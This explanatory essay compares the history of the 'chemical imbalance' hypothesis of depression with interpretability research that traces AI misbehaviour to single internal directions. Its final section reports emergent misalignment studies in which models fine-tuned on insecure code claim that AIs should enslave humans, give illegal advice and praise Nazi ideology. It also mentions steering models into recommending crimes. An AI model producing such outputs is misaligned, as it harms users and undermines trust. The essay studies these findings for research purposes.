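# The "Chemical Imbalance" Hypothesis of Depression and Single-Cause Explanations of AI Misbehaviour

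## Brain chemistry, model internals and what a single-cause claim says

The "chemical imbalance" hypothesis of depression is the idea that people become depressed because they have too little of certain chemical messengers in the brain, chiefly serotonin and norepinephrine. Scientists call the versions they tested the monoamine hypothesis, because both messengers are monoamines. The psychiatrist Joseph Schildkraut set out an influential early version in 1965, and a much simpler one later appeared in television advertising. In Scientific American's *Is Depression Just Bad Chemistry?*, the psychologists Hal Arkowitz and Scott Lilienfeld quote a commercial for the antidepressant Zoloft, which said that the cause of depression is unknown but that depression "may be related to an imbalance of natural chemicals". In a 2007 survey of 262 American undergraduates, 84.7 percent thought it likely that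 chemical imbalances cause depression. Researchers have since revised the hypothesis heavily.

Similar explanations now appear in research on artificial intelligence. Language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes produce false or harmful text. Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside these models, have traced some of these failures to a single internal pattern that they can strengthen or weaken. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, an account for lay readers, describes the hope of finding the parts of a model responsible for dishonesty or bias and redesigning them.

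Showing that an intervention on one mechanism makes a problem better or worse is not enough to show that the mechanism causes the problem. Psychiatrists have argued for decades about what more is needed in the case of monoamines and depression. It is less clear how much of their experience applies to language models, since researchers can measure, copy and take apart a model in ways that are impossible with a living brain.

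### Monoamines and the diagnosis of depression

Nerve cells pass signals to one another across narrow gaps called synapses. The sending cell stores messenger molecules in small sacs (vesicles). An electrical impulse makes the vesicles empty into the gap, and the molecules cross it and bind to receptors, which are proteins on the receiving cell that respond to that messenger. *The Biogenic Amines* (Purves, Augustine and Fitzpatrick, 2001), a neuroscience textbook chapter, lists five amine messengers: serotonin, histamine, and the catecholamines dopamine, norepinephrine and epinephrine. Theories of depression have mostly concerned serotonin and norepinephrine.

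The signal ends when the messenger is cleared from the gap, either by reuptake or by chemical breakdown. In reuptake, transporter proteins in the sending cell's membrane pump the molecules back inside, driven by differences in sodium and chloride concentration across the membrane. According to *Implications for Combination Therapy of Selective Monoamine Reuptake Inhibitors on Dopamine Transporters*, the serotonin transporter is highly selective, while the dopamine and norepinephrine transporters each carry all three catecholamines. The enzyme monoamine oxidase breaks down monoamines in general, and according to Michigan State University's online textbook *Neurotransmitters*, it is the only enzyme that degrades serotonin. Once a cell has taken serotonin back, either the enzyme breaks it down or the cell packs it into vesicles for another release.

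A drug can therefore raise the amount of messenger in the gap by blocking either the enzyme or a transporter. Monoamine oxidase inhibitors block the enzyme. Most other antidepressants block transporters, though not all block the same ones, as *Do sex and gender matter in the pharmacological treatment of depression?* describes. Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), such as Zoloft and Prozac, block the serotonin transporter. The older tricyclic drugs block the serotonin and norepinephrine transporters, and bupropion blocks the norepinephrine and dopamine transporters. So doctors treat one diagnosis with drugs that act on different messengers.

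Clinicians make that diagnosis from symptoms. UpToDate's *DSM-5-TR diagnostic criteria for a major depressive episode* (2024) reproduces the rule from the manual that American psychiatrists use. A patient must have had five or more of the listed symptoms during the same two weeks, as a change from previous functioning, and at least one must be depressed mood or a loss of interest or pleasure. Clinicians leave out symptoms that another medical condition clearly explains. Macmillan's *Diagnosing Major Depressive Disorder* describes the other symptoms, which include trouble with appetite or sleep, physical agitation or lethargy, low energy, feelings of worthlessness or guilt, and difficulty concentrating. No item on the list refers to a brain chemical, and no laboratory test can settle doubtful cases. *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*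 notes that psychiatrists rely mainly on the clinical interview because they lack biomarkers, which are measurable biological signs of a disorder. The monoamine hypothesis is a proposal about what causes a group of symptoms that clinicians identified without reference to chemistry.

The first antidepressants came before the chemical imbalance hypothesis, although a common version of the history has scientists discovering a shortage of serotonin and then designing drugs to correct it. According to *How three different theories of depression converge at inflammation*, iproniazid was a tuberculosis drug and imipramine a failed treatment for psychosis, and doctors were using both against depression by the end of the 1950s. *Neural signaling mechanisms in depression* describes both discoveries as serendipitous. Schildkraut proposed his hypothesis several years later, partly to explain what these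 drugs did.

The hypothesis did influence the choice and design of later drugs, above all the SSRIs, which arrived in the 1980s. Accounts of the motive differ. Psychiatry at the Margins' *Twilight of the Psychopharmacologists* says that developers expected a drug specific to serotonin to work better than the older ones, and that it did not. *Did Serendipity Contribute to the Discovery of New Antidepressant Drugs?* emphasizes safety and tolerability, where the SSRIs were a clear improvement. The two accounts are compatible, and under either one, the success of the SSRIs as medicines does not test the hypothesis.

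### How a language model computes

A language model predicts the next piece of a text. It divides the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns each token a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list for every token, called an activation. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a mid-sized model, each activation has 3,584 entries. The model turns the last token's final activation into a probability for every possible next token, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

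Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe what happens within a layer of a transformer, the design that dominates current models. The layer adds to the activation and does not replace it:

activation after the layer = activation before it + attention output + perceptron output

A set of attention heads produces the attention output. Each head compares the current position in the text with the other positions available to it, gives each a weight, and brings over information in proportion to those weights. The perceptron, a small network that works on one position at a time, then transforms the result and often supplies stored facts. Because the whole computation is a running sum, researchers can split an activation into the contributions of separate components. They can also add a list of numbers partway through, a technique called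 steering.

An activation with 3,584 entries is a point in a space of 3,584 dimensions, and a direction is a line in that space. Multiplying each entry of the activation by the matching entry of the direction and adding the products gives a number that measures how far the activation lies along the line. According to the linear representation hypothesis, this number tracks the strength of a concept, for at least some concepts. Interpretability researchers began studying directions partly because individual neurons, the single entries in a perceptron's inner layer, often respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. Researchers call a direction or unit a feature once they have matched it to a recognisable concept. Barez and colleagues say that a feature's activity should predict the concept and that changing the activity should change the behaviour that goes with the concept, so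 a correlation alone is not enough.

A circuit is a set of components and the connections that carry information between them. In a well-known example, several attention heads work together to complete sentences such as "When Ann and Tom left, Tom gave the key to" with "Ann", the name that has appeared only once.

Everything described so far depends on the model's weights, the numbers set by training that stay fixed while the model is in use. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) distinguishes two ways of changing how a model behaves. One is to change its context, the text it is processing, and a new conversation undoes that change. The other is further training, or fine-tuning, which changes the weights by using new examples or rewarding some outputs over others. These changes carry over into every new conversation. Researchers produce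 emergent misalignment this way. They fine-tune a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as flawed computer code, and it then behaves badly in unrelated conversations.

### Involvement, control and cause

The claim that serotonin is "behind" depression, or that a certain direction is "behind" a model's lying, may mean any of three things. The weakest is that the mechanism differs, or carries relevant information, when the problem is present. A stronger claim is that changing the mechanism changes the problem. The strongest is that the mechanism produces the problem as it normally occurs, in untreated patients and unsteered models. A single-cause claim is of this last kind and also names one mechanism as the explanation.

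In their Scientific American article, Arkowitz and Lilienfeld use aspirin to illustrate the difference between controlling something and identifying its cause. Aspirin relieves headaches even though a lack of aspirin doesn't cause them. The relief shows only that the drug acts somewhere on a path that leads to pain. The headache may have begun elsewhere on that path, with a fever or a blow to the head, and the same tablet may help two people whose headaches have different causes.

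Arkowitz and Lilienfeld also argue that if antidepressants corrected the imbalance that underlies depression, all or most patients should recover on them, but a third of those treated do not improve. This argument is weaker than the aspirin example, because the figure could be the same if a serotonin shortage caused depression in some patients but not in others. The figure is evidence against a single chemical cause for everyone with the diagnosis, but it doesn't rule out a chemical cause for some.

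Involvement alone is easy to find in both brains and models. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish between the information an observer can extract from a system and the information the system uses. An observer can read the category of an object a person sees from activity across large parts of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise the object. Language models likewise encode grammatical properties that their task does not require.

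A readable difference in a model's activations may reveal little about what causes its behaviour. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports steering tests on seven models fine-tuned to give wrong answers, at the layer where a simple classifier had best read the activations. One of them, a version of Llama 3.1, had an error rate of 53 percent without steering. Pushing its activations along the chosen direction raised the rate to 80 percent. An equal push the opposite way should have lowered the rate if the direction governed wrong answers, but it raised it to 78 percent. Across all seven models, the effects were small compared with the noise and did not grow steadily with the size of the push. The paper concludes that they are not reliable evidence for or against a causal role.

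An intervention that controls behaviour without acting through the normal cause is harder to recognise, because it still produces the intended behaviour. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) looked for such interventions in two open models, Qwen and Llama. They wrote prompts that taught a task by example, such as translating English words into Spanish, and then spoiled each prompt by shuffling the answers among the examples. From the intact prompts they built an averaged steering vector for the task. Adding it at one layer pushed the models back towards the right answer on spoiled prompts. For comparison, the researchers copied in the activations from the intact prompt at that layer and every later one. Steering produced 54 percent of the gain from copying in Qwen and 82 percent in Llama.

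The steering vectors, however, were 77 times as long in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama, as the typical difference between a model's own activations on intact and spoiled prompts. When Shih and colleagues shrank them to that natural size, the gain fell below 2 percent. Copying in the model's natural activation at that single layer also did almost nothing. In Qwen, three other vectors worked at least as well as the intended one when scaled to its length: the difference between the model's activations on the intact and spoiled versions of a prompt, an average of such differences, and the steering vector for another task. So the large vector controlled the answer without restoring the state in which the model normally gives it, at least at the layer tested. Shih and colleagues examined only one task and one layer per model, picked because steering worked well there, and the natural state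 may be spread over several layers.

The same researchers also report a case in which an edit did change something the model computes from. They fine-tuned a model to follow a small puzzle move by move and write down each position. Each position included a hidden bit that depended on the order of the moves. The researchers flipped this bit in the activations and left the written text alone. If the model computes from the bit, it should apply the next move to the altered position, and the puzzle's rules determine the result. The model gave that result 80 percent of the time in one version of the puzzle and 91 percent in another, compared with about 2 percent after random edits of the same kind. When the researchers substituted a different next move, the result changed to match. This is much better evidence than a changed answer alone, because the hypothesis predicted which answer would follow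 under each condition, but few harmful behaviours have rules exact enough for such predictions.

Even when disabling a component has a strong effect, part of that effect may come from the rest of the system. Hu and colleagues cite work on zebra finches in which briefly silencing one brain region disrupts the bird's song at once, while permanent damage causes only a temporary deficit. The sudden silencing disturbs other circuits that depend on the region. Similarly, in language models, later components partly compensate for attention heads that researchers have removed.

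### Psychiatric language and earlier comparisons

AI researchers already borrow from psychology and psychiatry. Anthropic, which develops Claude, has a "Model Psych" team. Jack Lindsey, who leads it, says in *Jack Lindsey*, his profile for the research mentoring programme MATS, that the team studies the internal basis of things like introspection, personas and representations of emotion. The Verge's *Anthropic studied what gives an AI system its 'personality'* refers to a new "AI psychiatry" team led by Lindsey. Anthropic has also reported that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 has patterns of activity that correspond to emotion concepts and affect its behaviour.

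Some of this language is deliberate. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) recommend reasoning about an AI assistant in human terms. They argue that a model first learns from text to simulate many characters, and that later training draws out and refines one of them. De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) are more guarded in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* They find that language models and people with memory disorders both fill gaps with plausible inventions, but say the mechanisms are fundamentally different.

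Schulz and Scheuber audited 43 studies that describe machines in psychiatric terms or induce a comparable state in them. In one, GPT-4 scored as highly anxious on a clinical questionnaire after it was given a story about a traumatic event, and its score fell after a relaxation text. A model trained on human writing could produce both results by continuing the text as people would, with no inner process resembling anxiety. None of the 43 studies ruled out this explanation, so Schulz and Scheuber's audit is a reason for caution.

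Others have borrowed theories or methods from medicine. *Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models* (2025) applies to models the theory that a mental disorder is a loop of symptoms that sustain one another. That theory is itself a rival to single-cause accounts. *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) proposes brain damage as an outside standard for deciding which parts of a model are necessary, because injuries show which brain regions a task requires, whereas scans show only which are active during it. In *Model Medicine*, Jeong (2026) compares interpretability to anatomy in the sixteenth to nineteenth centuries, a stage before any reliable practice of diagnosis, and admits that the proposed discipline's treatment branch is entirely theoretical.

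Hu and colleagues come closest to giving a historical warning, but they draw it from the history of neuroscience. Researchers first explained how the brain represents objects by pointing to single cells that respond to faces, and later had to consider whole populations of cells and their activity over time. Those who studied image-recognition networks then repeated the sequence, finding units that detected objects before learning that this selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's importance. A forum commenter, fiora starlight, has made an informal comparison with drugs, likening steering to flooding the brain with a neurotransmitter while granting that many of the particular effects are not much alike. No one appears to have published a comparison between the history of the monoamine hypothesis and single-cause explanations of model behaviour.

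## How the effects of drugs became a theory of depression

The monoamine hypothesis grew out of observations of three drugs that came into use in the 1950s. Iproniazid and imipramine relieved depression, while reserpine, a treatment for high blood pressure and psychosis, seemed to cause it. All three changed the amount or the effect of monoamines in the brain, and between 1965 and 1967 several psychiatrists proposed that depression might involve a shortage of them. They had very little evidence from depressed people who were not taking drugs.

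### Iproniazid, reserpine and imipramine

Iproniazid and isoniazid are chemically related drugs that were first used to treat tuberculosis. As the psychiatrist Thomas Ban recounts in *Pharmacotherapy of depression*, doctors noticed that both made some patients overactive and euphoric. In 1952 the biochemist Ernst Zeller and his associates discovered that iproniazid blocks monoamine oxidase, the enzyme that breaks down monoamines. A few years later, researchers used a new instrument, the spectrophotofluorimeter, to track monoamine levels in animals' brains and found that iproniazid raised both serotonin and norepinephrine. In 1957 two groups reported that the drug helped depressed patients.

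Reserpine has the opposite effect on monoamines. It comes from the root of *Rauwolfia serpentina*, a plant long used in Indian medicine, and reached the Western market in 1952. *The effects of reserpine on depression* (Strawbridge, Javed and colleagues, 2022) explains that the drug disables the transporter that loads monoamines into vesicles. Monoamine oxidase then breaks down the monoamines left outside the vesicles, which depletes the cell's supply.

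The claim that reserpine causes depression began with a handful of case reports. In *Mental Depression in Hypertensive Patients Treated for Long Periods with Large Doses of Reserpine* (1954), the physician Edward Freis described five patients in Washington who became depressed while taking the drug for high blood pressure. One was a 44-year-old professor who lost his self-confidence, avoided his friends and wished for death. He began to improve two days after his doctors stopped the drug and was back to normal within a week.

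Imipramine was harder to explain, because it does not block monoamine oxidase and it acts on several messenger systems, including histamine and acetylcholine. The company Geigy had selected it and 41 other compounds from its chemical library while searching for antihistamines and tranquillisers. The psychiatrist Roland Kuhn reported in 1957 that it relieved depression. Gerald Klerman and Jonathan Cole confirmed this in 1965 by pooling 23 studies with 1,009 patients, in which 65 percent improved on imipramine and 31 percent on placebo. According to Ban, Julius Axelrod and his associates discovered in 1961 that imipramine blocks the reuptake of norepinephrine. Both kinds of antidepressant could now be seen as strengthening the same chemical signal.

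Joseph Schildkraut reached a similar view from a surprising result of his own. As a trainee psychiatrist in Boston, he helped to run a small randomised trial that measured vanillylmandelic acid (VMA), a breakdown product of norepinephrine, in the urine of depressed patients. The body needs the enzyme monoamine oxidase to make VMA, so the researchers expected VMA to fall in patients taking phenelzine, which blocks the enzyme, and to stay the same in those taking imipramine or a placebo. It fell with phenelzine and did not change with placebo, but it also fell with imipramine. In his later autobiographical essay *The Catecholamine Hypothesis: Before and Thereafter*, Schildkraut says that this finding led him to the pharmacological literature. He came to think that imipramine kept norepinephrine from getting back to the enzyme inside the cell.

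He repeated the measurement at the National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), with a period on placebo before and after the drug. VMA fell soon after patients started imipramine and rose again when they stopped, but the patients, who were living on a supportive ward, stayed well. So the fall in VMA was an effect of the drug and was not needed for the recovery to last. Another breakdown product, normetanephrine, rose gradually, at about the time the patients began to feel better. Researchers took it as a sign of how much norepinephrine cells were releasing into the synapse, and Schildkraut found the timing encouraging. The timing was weak evidence of a causal link, because anything that changes slowly over several weeks of treatment will tend to coincide with improvement.

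### From the drugs to the illness

The argument that came out of this work can be set out in five steps:

1. Monoamine oxidase inhibitors raise norepinephrine in the brain and relieve depression.
2. Imipramine strengthens the effects of norepinephrine and relieves depression.
3. Reserpine depletes norepinephrine and can cause depression.
4. Therefore, when a drug changes the amount of norepinephrine acting at its receptors, mood changes in the same direction.
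5. Therefore, some or all depressions in people who have taken no drug involve too little norepinephrine at those receptors.

Schildkraut's 1965 paper, *The Catecholamine Hypothesis of Affective Disorders*, is more careful than this outline. He proposed that "some, if not all" depressions are associated with an absolute or relative shortage of catecholamines, especially norepinephrine, at receptors in the brain, and that elation might be associated with an excess. But he warned about the last step, writing that a rigorous extrapolation from drug studies to the disease process "clearly cannot be made". He called the clinical findings limited and inconclusive, and said that the available data could neither confirm nor reject the hypothesis. For the time being, its value was "heuristic", as a way for researchers and clinicians to organise what they knew about drugs that alter mood.

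A little of the evidence did not depend on drugs. In 1957 and 1958 two groups reported that patients with manic-depressive illness excreted more epinephrine and norepinephrine when manic than when depressed. This fits the hypothesis, but the patients' greater activity when manic could also have raised their output of both chemicals.

The wording of the hypothesis also meant that no single negative result could decisively refute it. A patient with normal norepinephrine could still have a "relative" decrease, and a patient without even a relative decrease could have a depression the hypothesis didn't cover, since it applied to "some, if not all" depressions. Schildkraut had good reason to hedge, given how little anyone knew.

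Readers of Schildkraut's paper saw only part of the evidence he had collected. Its subtitle is "A Review of Supporting Evidence", and he explains how it got that name in an interview, *The Catecholamine Hypothesis*. He had first written a critical review, but the negative and disputed findings were overwhelming his argument. A colleague, Richard Green, told him that keeping them all in would kill the story, and advised him to change the title instead. Schildkraut took the advice. Asked what the problems were, he mentioned the weeks antidepressants take to work, a muddled literature on animals, and cocaine, which blocks the reuptake of norepinephrine and dopamine but did not seem to be an effective antidepressant. Cocaine is a counterexample to the fourth step, since it strengthened the norepinephrine signal without relieving depression.

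The subtitle accurately describes the paper's contents, and the abstract doesn't overstate what the paper proves. But a review of supporting evidence can't show how strong a hypothesis is, because it leaves out the findings that would lower a reader's confidence. Schildkraut said that he had "not nearly enough data" to feel confident. He privately decided that if the paper embarrassed him, he would give up research and practise psychotherapy.

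William Bunney and John Davis published a similar review, *Norepinephrine in Depressive Reactions*, in the same year. They had read Schildkraut's draft, which had circulated at NIMH for close to a year, and they thanked him in a footnote. Both papers also drew on the same small body of drug research, so their agreement was not independent confirmation of the idea.

In Britain, Alec Coppen gave more weight to serotonin in his 1967 review, *The Biochemistry of Affective Disorders*. Researchers had been interested in serotonin and mood since the 1950s, when they found that the hallucinogen LSD blocks serotonin receptors outside the brain and wondered whether it did the same inside. The three drugs supported Coppen's version about as well as Schildkraut's. Iproniazid raises both serotonin and norepinephrine, reserpine depletes both, and imipramine acts on both systems. Schildkraut acknowledged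 in his abstract that amines other than the catecholamines may contribute to reserpine's effects. So even readers who accepted the whole argument could not tell from these drugs which chemical was in short supply.

### Isoniazid and the enzyme

The first step assumes that iproniazid relieves depression *because* it blocks monoamine oxidase. Isoniazid, the parent compound of iproniazid, does not block the enzyme, yet Ban cites two reports, from 1952 and 1953, that it helped depressed patients. *The three faces of antidepressants* (1999) likewise describes isoniazid as effective in depression without any significant action on monoamine systems. If that is right, a drug can relieve depression without blocking the enzyme, and some or all of iproniazid's effect may come from another property that the two drugs share.

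The reports on isoniazid are not strong evidence, however. They predate the first randomised trial in psychiatry to compare a drug group with a placebo group, which appeared in 1955. In Klerman and Cole's pooled data, almost a third of depressed patients improved on placebo, so a doctor who gave isoniazid to a series of patients would have seen many of them get better even if the drug did nothing. And even if isoniazid did relieve depression, blocking the enzyme could also relieve it, because two drugs can treat the same condition in different ways.

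The chemist Alfred Burger, whom Ban quotes, wrote in 1977 that the role of the enzyme monoamine oxidase was still "a matter of speculation". Inhibition of the enzyme had guided the development of many early antidepressants, but Burger thought it might have been only a lucky lead, and a side effect of the drugs rather than the source of their benefit. This possibility was easy to overlook because chemists chose compounds that blocked the enzyme, so all the resulting drugs blocked it, whether or not that was what helped patients.

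### Does reserpine cause depression?

Reserpine was especially important to the argument because it was the only one of the three drugs with which monoamines fell first and depression seemed to follow. Iproniazid and imipramine show only that strengthening the monoamine signal may relieve existing depression.

Freis's five cases are suggestive but leave a lot of room for doubt. He blamed reserpine because it was the only drug that all five patients took, and because he saw nothing similar in patients taking other blood pressure drugs without it. Four recovered after stopping it, though one of them also had electroshock treatment. Four of the patients had been taking 1 to 2 milligrams a day, more than doctors usually advised. One woman became depressed after a trip to visit her mother, and one man immediately after his daughter's wedding.

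Freis was also unsure what to call the condition. Several patients were withdrawn, lethargic and unhappy, but they were not anxious and did not lose their appetite or weight. But all five felt that life was not worth living, and two considered suicide, so their state was more than sleepiness. Freis asked other doctors to confirm or reject his suggestion as they gained experience.

Contrary evidence came a year later, from the 1955 trial mentioned above. Davies and Shepherd, at the Maudsley Hospital in England, compared reserpine with placebo in anxious and depressed patients and reported that reserpine helped. Few people who cite the monoamine hypothesis mention this trial, although a randomised comparison is normally stronger evidence than five case reports.

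Shepherd's trial does not settle whether reserpine causes depression. 1boringoldman's *Not So Bad Pharma*, a blog post on drug trials, points out that the trial lasted only six weeks and argues that reserpine can cause severe depression over a longer period. In each of Freis's cases, the patient had taken the drug for at least two months before becoming depressed, so a six-week trial would have missed them all. The post also reports that Shepherd's statistical calculations do not hold up when rechecked.

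Strawbridge and colleagues made the first systematic review of the question, almost seventy years after Freis. They looked for studies with at least ten adult participants that compared people taking reserpine with people not taking it, or the same people before and after. They found 35:

| Overall finding | Studies | Typical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Some depressive effect | 11 | Not depressed at the start (10 of 11 studies) |
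| No effect | 13 | Mostly not depressed at the start |
| Possible benefit | 11 | Psychiatric patients, some or all of them depressed in 7 studies |

The even split is weak evidence by itself, because a count gives a small, poor study the same weight as a large, careful one. Strawbridge and colleagues counted studies because the methods differed too much to combine the results statistically. They judged 30 of the 35 studies to be at high risk of bias. Of the other five, all small, three pointed to a benefit and two to a depressive effect. Most of the 35 relied on a clinician's impression rather than an established scale.

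The difference in participants may explain part of the disagreement. People who are depressed when a study begins often improve with time, whatever they take, while people who are well can only stay the same or get worse. Before-and-after comparisons therefore tend to make reserpine look helpful in depressed patients and harmful in everyone else. Length of treatment also matters. None of the studies that suggested a benefit treated patients for more than six months. Those studies also tended to use higher doses, which one would expect to cause more depression if it simply followed from depletion. Two individual studies did find more depression at higher doses.

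One set of figures in the review suggests that reserpine can cause depression. Among patients without a psychiatric illness, the pooled rate of depression was 23 percent on reserpine and 1 percent on placebo. Among psychiatric patients, the rates were 27 and 10 percent. But the placebo rates come from far fewer people than the reserpine rates, and partly from different studies, so these are not randomised comparisons. Clinicians may also have recorded some of reserpine's other effects as depression. The drug can cause sedation and akathisia, a distressing restlessness that doctors easily mistake for a mood disturbance.

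*The myth of reserpine-induced depression*, by Baumeister, Hawkins and Uzelac (2003), goes further and argues that reserpine does not cause depression at all. Baumeister and colleagues say the belief survived because psychiatrists were reluctant to give up the monoamine hypothesis, which guided research, raised the standing of their profession and helped to justify treatment with drugs. That may explain why so few people questioned the claim, but it has no bearing on whether it is true. Strawbridge and colleagues' more modest conclusion, that the evidence is inconsistent and mostly poor, is easier to defend.

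A third possibility is that reserpine brings on depression only in people already prone to it. *Reserpine the maligned antihypertensive* (1985) describes a group of reserpine patients with what it calls true depression, most of whom needed electroshock treatment. Of these patients, 83 percent had been depressed before. Among those who recovered, a third later needed treatment for another depression, and a fifth were taking reserpine again, at lower doses, without trouble. Some of the depressions that occurred on reserpine may have been recurrences that would have happened anyway. *Interactions of pharmacological agents which alter biogenic amine metabolism and depression* (1979) argues that because only a small proportion of patients became severely depressed, something besides the change in monoamines must have been critical. On this view, a fall in monoamines may contribute to depression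 in some people but isn't enough to cause it.

Even proof that reserpine causes depression would not have shown that norepinephrine was responsible. Reserpine also depletes serotonin and dopamine, and according to Ban it imitates some effects of acetylcholine, a messenger that is not a monoamine.

### Ban's two confusions

Looking back, Ban writes that researchers mistook the reversal of reserpine's effects in animals for antidepressant action, and mistook how a drug works for how an illness arises.

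Rats given reserpine become sluggish and cold, their eyelids droop and they get diarrhoea. Imipramine prevents or reverses these effects. In the early 1960s Fridolin Sulser, Bernard Brodie and their colleagues studied desipramine, which the body makes from imipramine and which acts mainly on norepinephrine. Desipramine reversed the effects of reserpine in ordinary rats, but not in rats whose catecholamines the researchers had first depleted with another drug. The experiment showed that desipramine needs catecholamines to counteract reserpine in rats.

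Researchers then inferred that desipramine relieves depression through norepinephrine. This inference works only if a rat on reserpine resembles a depressed person in the relevant respect. Nobody had shown that it does, and the link between reserpine and human depression was uncertain. Reserpine gives rats drooping eyelids and diarrhoea, which are not symptoms of depression. Drug companies nevertheless used reserpine reversal to screen for new antidepressants for decades.

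Ban's other criticism applies even if imipramine does work through norepinephrine. A drug may act far from where an illness starts, as in the earlier example of aspirin and headaches, and may even relieve it by compensating for a fault in a different system. Ban argues that people kept believing in a norepinephrine deficiency even after researchers had lowered catecholamines in patients and drugs that selectively raise norepinephrine had proved no better than others.

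The comparison of drugs damages the norepinephrine deficiency account less than Ban suggests. Imipramine also raises norepinephrine, so the account does not require a more selective drug to work better. Drugs aimed at serotonin are a bigger problem for the account because they work about as well. In the trial data that Ban reproduces, 68 percent of patients responded to imipramine and 40 percent to its placebo, compared with 67 and 39 percent for fluvoxamine, an SSRI. If depression were only a shortage of norepinephrine, a drug that acts selectively on serotonin should not help so many people, unless it also raises norepinephrine indirectly.

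Schildkraut clearly warned against the second mistake in his 1965 abstract. The confusion arose when others repeated the hypothesis without the warning.

### The case for the hypothesis

Ban's criticisms concern whether the hypothesis was true or well supported, but Schildkraut defended it chiefly on other grounds. When he arrived at NIMH, he was shocked to find that the laboratory scientists who studied norepinephrine did not talk to the psychiatrists who treated depression, though they worked one corridor apart. He wrote the paper so that both groups would read it. The hypothesis gave a common explanation for findings that had seemed largely unrelated, on a tuberculosis drug, a blood pressure drug, a failed tranquilliser and the urine of a few dozen patients.

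The catecholamine hypothesis was also far more precise than the ideas Schildkraut had learned as a trainee. In Boston he once asked about five of his supervisors to define "psychotic depression", a term they all used, and each gave a different answer. One said that the patient had a psychotic ego, and it is hard to imagine an experiment that could have disproved this. The catecholamine hypothesis specified a group of chemicals, a place in the brain and a direction of change. Although it was hedged, researchers could use it to decide what to measure in patients, which chemicals to deplete and which drugs to compare, and they spent the following decades running these studies. Many of the results went against the hypothesis, which is some evidence that it was testable.

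In his essay, Schildkraut says that the paper set the agenda for biological research on depression for 25 years and became the most cited article in the history of the *American Journal of Psychiatry*. Those are measures of influence, and an incorrect hypothesis can be very influential. He also writes that the paper's ideas reached the general public and helped to lessen the stigma of mental illness by teaching people that many disorders are related to "chemical imbalances". By then the phrase was being used without the qualifications in his abstract, including the one about reasoning from drugs to disease.

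## How the effects of steering become a theory of misbehaviour

Interpretability researchers can often change a model's behaviour before they know what causes it. They have steered well-behaved models into recommending crimes and badly behaved models into behaving almost normally. Since 2025, several groups have used such experiments to argue that some kinds of misbehaviour depend on a few directions inside the model. Their main example is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects.

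### Finding and using a direction

The simplest way to find a direction is to compare two sets of answers. Researchers collect pairs of answers to the same questions, one harmful (misaligned) and one harmless (aligned), and record the model's activations at one layer as it processes them. They average the activations over the tokens of each answer, then over all the answers in each set, and subtract:

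v = average activation for misaligned answers − average activation for aligned answers

The result, v, is the difference-in-means direction. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, computed it from 50 pairs of answers. Dividing v by its length gives u, a vector of length one that points the same way.

Steering adds a multiple of the direction to an activation h. The number a sets the strength of the push, and a negative a pushes the opposite way:

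steered activation = h + a·v

Ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along the direction. The term h·u is the number that measures how far along it the activation lies:

ablated activation = h − (h·u)u

Suppose activations had only two entries, and the average was (3, 1) for misaligned answers and (1, 1) for aligned ones. Then v is (2, 0) and u is (1, 0). Adding v to (1, 1) gives (3, 1), so steering with a strength of one turns the average aligned activation into the average misaligned one. To ablate the direction from an activation h of (2.5, 2), a researcher computes h·u = 2.5 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 2.5, then subtracts 2.5 × (1, 0), which leaves (0, 2). The first entry is now 0, while the average for aligned answers is 1, so ablation has removed the direction without making the activation normal.

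The direction includes every average difference between the two sets of answers, whether or not it relates to harm. Suppose that the first entry tracked harmful intent and the second tracked sarcasm, and that the misaligned answers happened to be more sarcastic too. The averages might then be (3, 3) and (1, 1), which makes v (2, 2) and u about (0.71, 0.71). A harmful answer in a sober tone, at (3, 1), and a harmless sarcastic one, at (1, 3), would both lie about 2.83 along the direction, so a researcher with only this measurement could not tell them apart. Steering would make the model both more harmful and more sarcastic.

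In a real model nobody knows in advance what the thousands of entries stand for, so a mixture like this is hard to notice. Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge that their direction may also encode differences in content or style, and they use it only to help locate components. The experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first suggested that a few good examples could correct a misaligned model almost at once, but most of this effect came from a superficial difference in the length of the training answers. A partial remedy is to compare the same text under different conditions. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) had a model read each answer twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as careful, so the answer's content could not explain the difference.

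### The discovery of emergent misalignment

A group that included Jan Betley and Owain Evans first reported emergent misalignment in February 2025. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) recounts the discovery and adds new experiments. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks in which every answer was code with a security flaw and no comment. As they expected, the model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time on new tasks. But its replies to harmless questions unrelated to code also included claims that AIs should enslave humans, illegal advice and praise for Nazi ideology. On a selected set of questions, 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. The figure for the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50 percent.

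These rates depend heavily on the questions. Nadaf points out that the 20 percent comes from eight selected questions, and that the rate was 6 percent on 48 preregistered ones. Asking for answers formatted as code, as in the training data, also raised the rate. So the percentages are useful for comparing models on the same test, but they don't measure how often a misaligned model would misbehave in ordinary use.

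The control experiments are more informative than the rates. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for example for a security lesson. Models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did comply but were not broadly misaligned, while the insecure-code models still refused most such requests. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the effect depends on the intent the assistant appears to have in the training examples, and not only on their content.

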